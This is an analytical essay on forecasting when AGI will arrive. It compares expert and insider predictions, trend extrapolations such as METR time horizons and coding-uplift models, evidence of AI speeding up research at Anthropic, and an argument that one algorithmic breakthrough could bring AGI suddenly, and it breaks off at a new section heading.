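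In an older post, *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, doubted Legg's prediction that AGI was not far off. Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. Marcus complained that Legg had made the definition easier to meet since the two had discussed it the year before. The complaint has some force, because a forecaster who loosens the definition can keep the same date without being right about the original target. Legg's present scale at least makes the lower standard explicit.

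The optimists acknowledge that current models have serious gaps. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that LLMs lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could already automate white-collar jobs. Kokotajlo expects automated AI research to quickly reduce AI's need for huge amounts of data.

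The dispute is partly about whether LLMs can help to invent whatever comes after them. Critics who think AGI is far off must explain why thousands of LLM-based researchers, working around the clock, would not discover what AGI still requires, while optimists must explain why systems with poor judgment about open-ended problems would succeed.

### Why insiders may know better

Leaders of AI companies see unreleased systems and know how the next training run is going. They have also been among the most accurate about recent progress, according to 80,000 Hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, likewise finds them only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

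The reaction to METR's report gives some support to this view. Many outsiders revised their forecasts only after METR confirmed from inside Anthropic what the company was already saying about its pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, criticized them for waiting, arguing that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports should have persuaded them months earlier.

But inside knowledge does not extend very far into the future. Someone who has already used a model due out next spring has an advantage in forecasting next year, but an executive's view of the models of 2030 rests on the same public trends and arguments that everyone else has. It would make sense to give insiders' forecasts a lot of weight for the next year or two and much less beyond that.

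### Why to discount them

The usual objection is that companies have a commercial interest in saying AGI is always a few years away, because it helps them raise money and recruit staff. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. He also runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May.

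Self-interest does not fully explain these forecasts, though. *Shane Legg*, from Frontier Voices' archive of statements by AI leaders, reports that in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg first gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Erdil works for the same company as Legg, but his median forecast is 2040. Kokotajlo and Patel sell no AI models, yet their dates are among the earliest. Critics can have a financial stake too. LeCun, for example, left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of AI he recommends.

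Selection bias is harder to correct for than salesmanship. People who thought AGI was a century away mostly did not found companies to build it, so even perfectly honest leaders of these companies would, as a group, be more optimistic than equally informed people in other careers. Metaculus may have a milder version of this problem, as 80,000 Hours suspects that the platform's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

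Vague wording also protects public figures from being wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. That range starts in January 2027, but because he said "almost" twice, he could defend the statement against a good deal of contrary evidence. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions that were precise enough to check, and by September it had counted one success and four failures.

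### Many voices, few sources

Well-known forecasters tend to change their AGI dates in the same direction at around the same time, so a dozen of them predicting AGI by 2030 may not amount to a dozen independent pieces of evidence. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plotted the changing forecasts of 15 people and groups, including Hassabis, Amodei, Erdil and Metaculus. From 2023 to 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later and only one moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The comparison is rough because the author had to stretch some of the definitions to fit.

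Forecasts moved earlier again in November, when the AI Futures Project and Patel both published new dates after METR's report on Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also warned that the crucial period might be very close. He sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year, according to a summary by Patel quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

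These forecasters also rely on each other. Patel wrote parts of his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and interviewed Christiano the same month. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the "key factors" on its AGI question.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this could matter. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

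n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 15 forecasts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones (15 ÷ 8). Nobody has measured the true correlation, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But even at 0.2, the 15 forecasts would be equivalent to only about four independent ones.

Forecasters can move together without copying one another, because strong new evidence should shift every sensible forecast in the same direction. A better sign of trouble is when forecasters can predict their own next revision. If they expect to move to an earlier date next month, they already have reasons to do so and should change the forecast today. The FutureSearch comparison admits to roughly this feeling. Mowshowitz suspects that many of November's changes were late corrections of this kind, but also worries that some people had gone too far and now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

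Old forecasts cause confusion because they keep circulating after the forecasters have abandoned them. In October 2026, Voss reported under a present-tense headline that Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034. Kokotajlo had made that revision in January, and by November he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

A few of these forecasts will be easy to check soon. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

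## How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong, and skeptics still cite him as a warning that experts can badly misjudge the future of their field. But his error alone doesn't show whether his colleagues made the same mistake, and finding out requires a large collection of forecasts.

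### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

About a third of the dates (21 of the 62 labeled as expert and 13 of the other 33) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the second explanation because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

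Because of a spreadsheet error, the paper also concluded that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

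Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions by AGI researchers and 47% of those by futurists, but only 27% of those by other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people who have built careers around AGI are the most likely to predict dates in this range.

There is also little evidence that the pattern held in every decade. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found almost no correlation (0.13) between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they placed AI. However, most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the data, and the only six from before 1980 were more optimistic than usual. A 1970s survey covered about ten times as many people, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala apparently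 counted it as one prediction. Simon's generation may therefore have been more cautious than its most quotable members. In later data too, AI Impacts (2015) found that public statements put human-level AI about a decade earlier than surveys did.

The AI Impacts surveys put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If forecasts always put AGI twenty years away, the gap would have stayed the same. However, the 2023 figure falls inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspiciously popular, as does LEAP's 2050 median, which was also 24 years away.

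### Eighteen months of underestimates

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake to Simon's. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts by various groups, including those Todd made as a LEAP panelist.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
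| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
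| AI solves a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd's forecasts were better than most but also tended to be too low. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

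That error is small in months, but it means the wait was up to three times as long as forecast. If delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, AGI "in two years" could mean two to six years. If leaders are up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, it could mean two to three years. Eighteen months of data is too little to tell which pattern holds.

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. The 2054 estimate comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, apparently the fourth AI Impacts round, which is now on the group's website. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

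Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, so an equally large step from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

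The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyzed 38 questions with known outcomes from a 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated AI's scores on three well-known benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than other participants did.

Even forecasts by people who follow the trends closely can quickly prove too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best measured figure was then about five hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The new measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

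### How the 2025 forecasting survey scored

For their 2025 survey, the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest questioned 421 volunteers, whose median date for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. Epoch AI published the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
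| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

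Some starting values were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%, and many participants knew this when they answered.

The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and far too low on Cybench. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. This error is more striking because they were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone. They also greatly overestimated how many people would worry about technology.

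### Bold dates that passed

Some prominent predictions were much too optimistic. In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" (Inquirer, *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025*, 2024). In April he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that his guess was "around the end of next year" (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). The Irish Times (2024) adds the condition that supplies of electricity and hardware keep up.

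Elsewhere in the interview, Musk said he expected AGI "probably next year, within two years", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*. That extended the deadline to April 2026. But late in 2024 he was still predicting AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

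AI at the end of 2025 did not satisfy that claim on any ordinary reading. Even in software, one of AI's strongest areas, the leading model on METR's tests failed about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours. But Musk barely changed his longer-range forecast. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, and in January 2026 he said by 2030 (Fortune, 2026).

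AI Forecast Ledger lists four failed predictions, including Musk's. Two others are that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site counts this as a failure because the number of radiologists grew. Hinton may well have been wrong, but growth in employment does not prove it, because his prediction was about ability.

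Skeptics have also misread the evidence. In April 2025, a forum essay predicted that on January 1, 2030, AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. One of its reasons was that leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. A reader replied that scores on such tests often stay low and then jump. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

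The essay's forecast for 2030 could still come true. The essay also said, reasonably, that even a perfect score would not show that a system was AGI. But it presented the low scores as evidence that progress would be slow, and they were poor evidence of that.

### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

Todd concluded that almost everyone underestimated AI, while most of the settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger were too optimistic. These results are compatible because they cover different kinds of predictions. Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts by groups of people, many of whom had no reason to say anything dramatic. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public claims, which often get attention because they are extreme.

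Accuracy also varied by subject. An analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 AI Impacts survey soon after ChatGPT appeared and found its forecasts for specific milestones "just right" overall.

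Reviewers can also disagree about a single forecast. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, citing the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the tasks AI completes with 80% reliability in the scenario were more than 100 times longer than those in data OpenAI and Google reported on their own use of AI.

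A hundredfold gap is almost seven doublings. According to Cotra, the length of the software tasks AI could complete doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, AI inside these companies would be at least three and a half years behind the scenario.

### Why a good short-term record may not carry over to AGI

Naam's comparison suggests caution, partly because benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and have a clear measure of success. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of AI research, is much tidier than real research on millions of lines of code. Someone could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong about when AI will handle the messier work. Revenue is a closer measure of usefulness, but it can grow quickly while AI assists workers without replacing them.

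The 2025 survey provides more direct evidence, and its results gave little reason to prefer 2030 to a later date for HLMI. The AI Futures Project observed that because participants were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, the participants' median date. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the survey's outcomes about as well as those who expected it sooner. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about how much work will remain after AI masters the benchmarks.

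It is also harder to learn from AGI forecasts, because a forecaster may wait decades for a single result. People who forecast benchmarks find out how large their error was within a year or so and can adjust, as Todd did by the end of 2025. Armstrong and Sotala list feedback among the main conditions for reliable expert judgment. They add that people predict fairly well when steady work will finish a project, but are much worse at predicting new insights. Recent forecasting accuracy should therefore carry over fairly well if AGI needs only more of the same work, but it may not if AGI needs an unknown idea.

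No forecast that AGI would arrive by a given date has yet come true. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field, because without them nobody can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecasts that have come true are negative ones, such as the majority view in the 1970s survey that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

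This record is bound to be one-sided until AGI exists, because every deadline that passes before then counts against an optimist and in favor of a skeptic. If AGI arrives in 2032, the record at the end of 2026 will look the same as if AGI were a century away.

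## Extrapolating trends and modelling AI progress

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend instead of asking people for their opinions. They measure something that grows steadily, decide how much of it AGI would need, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. Since 2020, forecasters have tried this with computing power, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up the people who build it. The growth rate usually comes from data, but forecasters rely mostly on judgment to decide how much AGI would need.

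### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain as a yardstick and worked in three steps:

1. Estimate how much calculation the brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
2. Estimate how much calculation it would take to train a machine of similar ability.
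3. Project when someone could afford that much, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

The middle step is the hardest. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second their brain has done roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Perhaps a machine could learn as much with a similar amount of computation. But evolution had to produce the brain first, and Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in that process performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

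Cotra gave little weight to these two extremes and most to estimates in between, which start from how much training neural networks of a given size need. That amount depends heavily on how long a system must act before it finds out whether it did well. Training takes far less compute if feedback comes after a second than if it comes after a month. Combining all the estimates gave a median date of around 2050.

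The worst error was in the third step. The best study of algorithmic progress at the time covered image recognition and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. Over a decade, halving every 30 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. In Cotra's model, the difference has the same effect as a training budget 2,000 times larger.

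Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A better estimate of algorithmic progress would not have fixed the method, because the two extreme anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude and we cannot tell from studying the brain which is closer to the truth. Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 without producing AGI, which is evidence against the most optimistic anchor but little evidence for or against the others. The method also does not account for what AI systems can do.

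### Time horizons

METR's time horizon starts from performance instead. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the success rate is 50%. Horizons for higher reliability are shorter. If b is 1, for example, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a three-hour horizon at 80%. These horizons measure how long a task takes a person, and the AI might finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

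METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace on the revised test at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. By METR's figures, the leading models' horizons reached roughly 12 hours at 50% reliability in March 2026 and about three hours at 80% reliability by May.

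The difference between the two rates soon becomes large. The table extends both lines from 12 hours in March 2026.

| Horizon at 50% reliability | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2028 | Spring 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that the slope matters more than whether the true horizon is now 12 or 16 hours. The faster rate supports this argument, since the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 16 in about six weeks. But the slope is uncertain too, partly because METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

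Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed acceleration since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other line.

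This result gives some support to the faster column, but it also suggests that the acceleration came from a specific invention, whose effect could fade. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been quickly raising the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Once that share is large, it has little room to grow. Extending the trend line also assumes that supplies of chips and energy keep up.

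The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy to check and which need few new ideas, and two to three times shorter than METR's on typical internal tasks at AI companies. A system with a 12-hour horizon on METR's measure might therefore manage 240-hour tasks of the first kind and four- to six-hour tasks of the second, and AGI would have to do both kinds.

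Finally, forecasters have to decide what horizon would be long enough. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for fully automated coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months (4 × log₂ 3). By August, the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon on METR's test corresponds to full automation.

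### A simple model of speedup

In August 2026, the project therefore adopted "coding uplift" as its preferred measure, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. With an uplift of 2, engineers work twice as fast. The target is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before SAR, which also requires choosing good experiments.

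The simplest version of the model assumes that the uplift minus one, which is the part AI adds, grows exponentially. If today's uplift is u and the added part doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

(u − 1) × 2^(t ÷ T)

Setting this equal to U − 1, where U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and solving for t gives

t = T × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The wait is 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Only today's uplift varies in the next table.

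| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average answer in Anthropic's April staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | METR's experiment, returning programmers | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | METR's experiment, new programmers | 44 months | April 2030 |

Reducing today's assumed uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays the Automated Coder by almost a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds under four months. The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it.

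The two highest estimates of uplift rely at least partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are unreliable. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The two lowest figures in the table come from METR's follow-up with newer AI, which found probable speedups. These figures are probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

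In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

Exaggerated survey answers distort the estimated doubling time less than the uplift itself. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff always overstate that part by the same factor, the growth rate calculated from their answers is still correct. But if they exaggerate more as excitement about AI grows, the calculated rate is too high. The surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who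 thought growth was slower.

The project's full model adds computing power, human researchers and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. It also includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. This lets the model forecast progress past the Automated Coder to SAR and TED-AI.

### How the project's dates moved

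The forecasts below are for different milestones, so the gaps between them do not simply measure changes of mind.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI; Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", slightly stronger than an Automated Coder, is 2030 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the previous model |
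| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives SAR a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR is likely in 2027; TED-AI has a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later in December 2025, largely because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved them partway back. New models had kept to METR's fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

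The November change was much larger, and its main cause was new evidence about the very thing that had led to the postponement.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit, took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

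METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

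METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

To find AI's contribution, one takes 80% of the increase above the old pace:

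1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Dividing the acceleration proportionally instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. Either way, AI had made research progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive the model had produced, put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. The speedup also put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

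However, the surprise depends on the central estimate. If the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one, the same calculation would give a speedup of 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Redwood Research researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

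To double the overall pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each used to contribute half, software has to contribute three times as much (1.5 instead of 0.5) to double the total while compute grows as before. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

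Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling output through labor alone takes nine times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, so the required speedup keeps rising. Cotra guesses that it is currently around tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

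Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which fits the estimate surprisingly well. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one number comes from self-reports and the other from a chain of rough assumptions. Changing the assumed importance of compute in the second step could easily move the estimate by several points.

### What the public evidence leaves open

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report before publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz infers from this that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be so, but METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

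The published data also fit more than one trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), an online commenter redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a single jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. The jump came with Claude Mythos, a larger family of models. On this reading, progress has still accelerated, but forecasters should not expect another jump every year. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the data for public models alone could even fit a jump with no lasting change of pace. The results for unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

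When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation is a bigger problem for the forecast, because underestimating older models makes later progress look faster than it was.

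Earlier in 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's estimate is strong evidence against that view for Anthropic, but not necessarily for the whole industry.

### Refitting a model after a surprise

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept the structure of their model but discarded the simulated runs that did not match the new estimate. Among the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because many of the runs that met the first condition had been growing faster than that.

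Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from data if the model is basically sound. Here, though, it keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model, and these tend to combine several extreme assumptions. If the model failed because it lacked something important, the surviving runs might match November's figure for the wrong reasons and give a poor forecast for 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. Filtering on a speedup of 1.7 also carries over any error in METR's estimate. If the true speedup were 1.24, far more of the slower runs would survive.

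The project therefore also used simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in research taste along a straight line gives SAR in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending staff-reported speedups gives mid-2028. The methods agree fairly closely, but they rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic, so a mistake about the company's past year would affect most of them.

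Other forecasters agree with the direction of the change but think it should be smaller. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderately changes his estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating afterward. He thinks the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labor. The shortage could still become serious once AI supplies far more labor than it does today.

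Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Sarma and colleagues say one of the field's main weaknesses is that influential models lack independent validation, and their guide recommends testing such models as rigorously as climate or economic models. The filtered model can be tested unusually soon, because its median date for SAR is only three months after publication.

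## The argument that one algorithmic advance could bring AGI suddenly

The AI Futures Project and other modelers extend trends measured on large language models (LLMs). Those trends may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive if it depends on a different kind of algorithm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AGI does depend on one. He expects a small group to find a far more powerful learning algorithm and to reach superintelligence within two years of the algorithm first showing promise, or perhaps within the same week.

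The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. He popularized a scenario in which a small team with little computing power builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or months. It advances this quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which the AI improves its own design and the improved version does the same. Byrnes keeps the small team and the speed but doesn't think they depend on self-improvement. An AI that does excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters, so the decisive step would come before self-improvement.

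This is a minority view. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

### A "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

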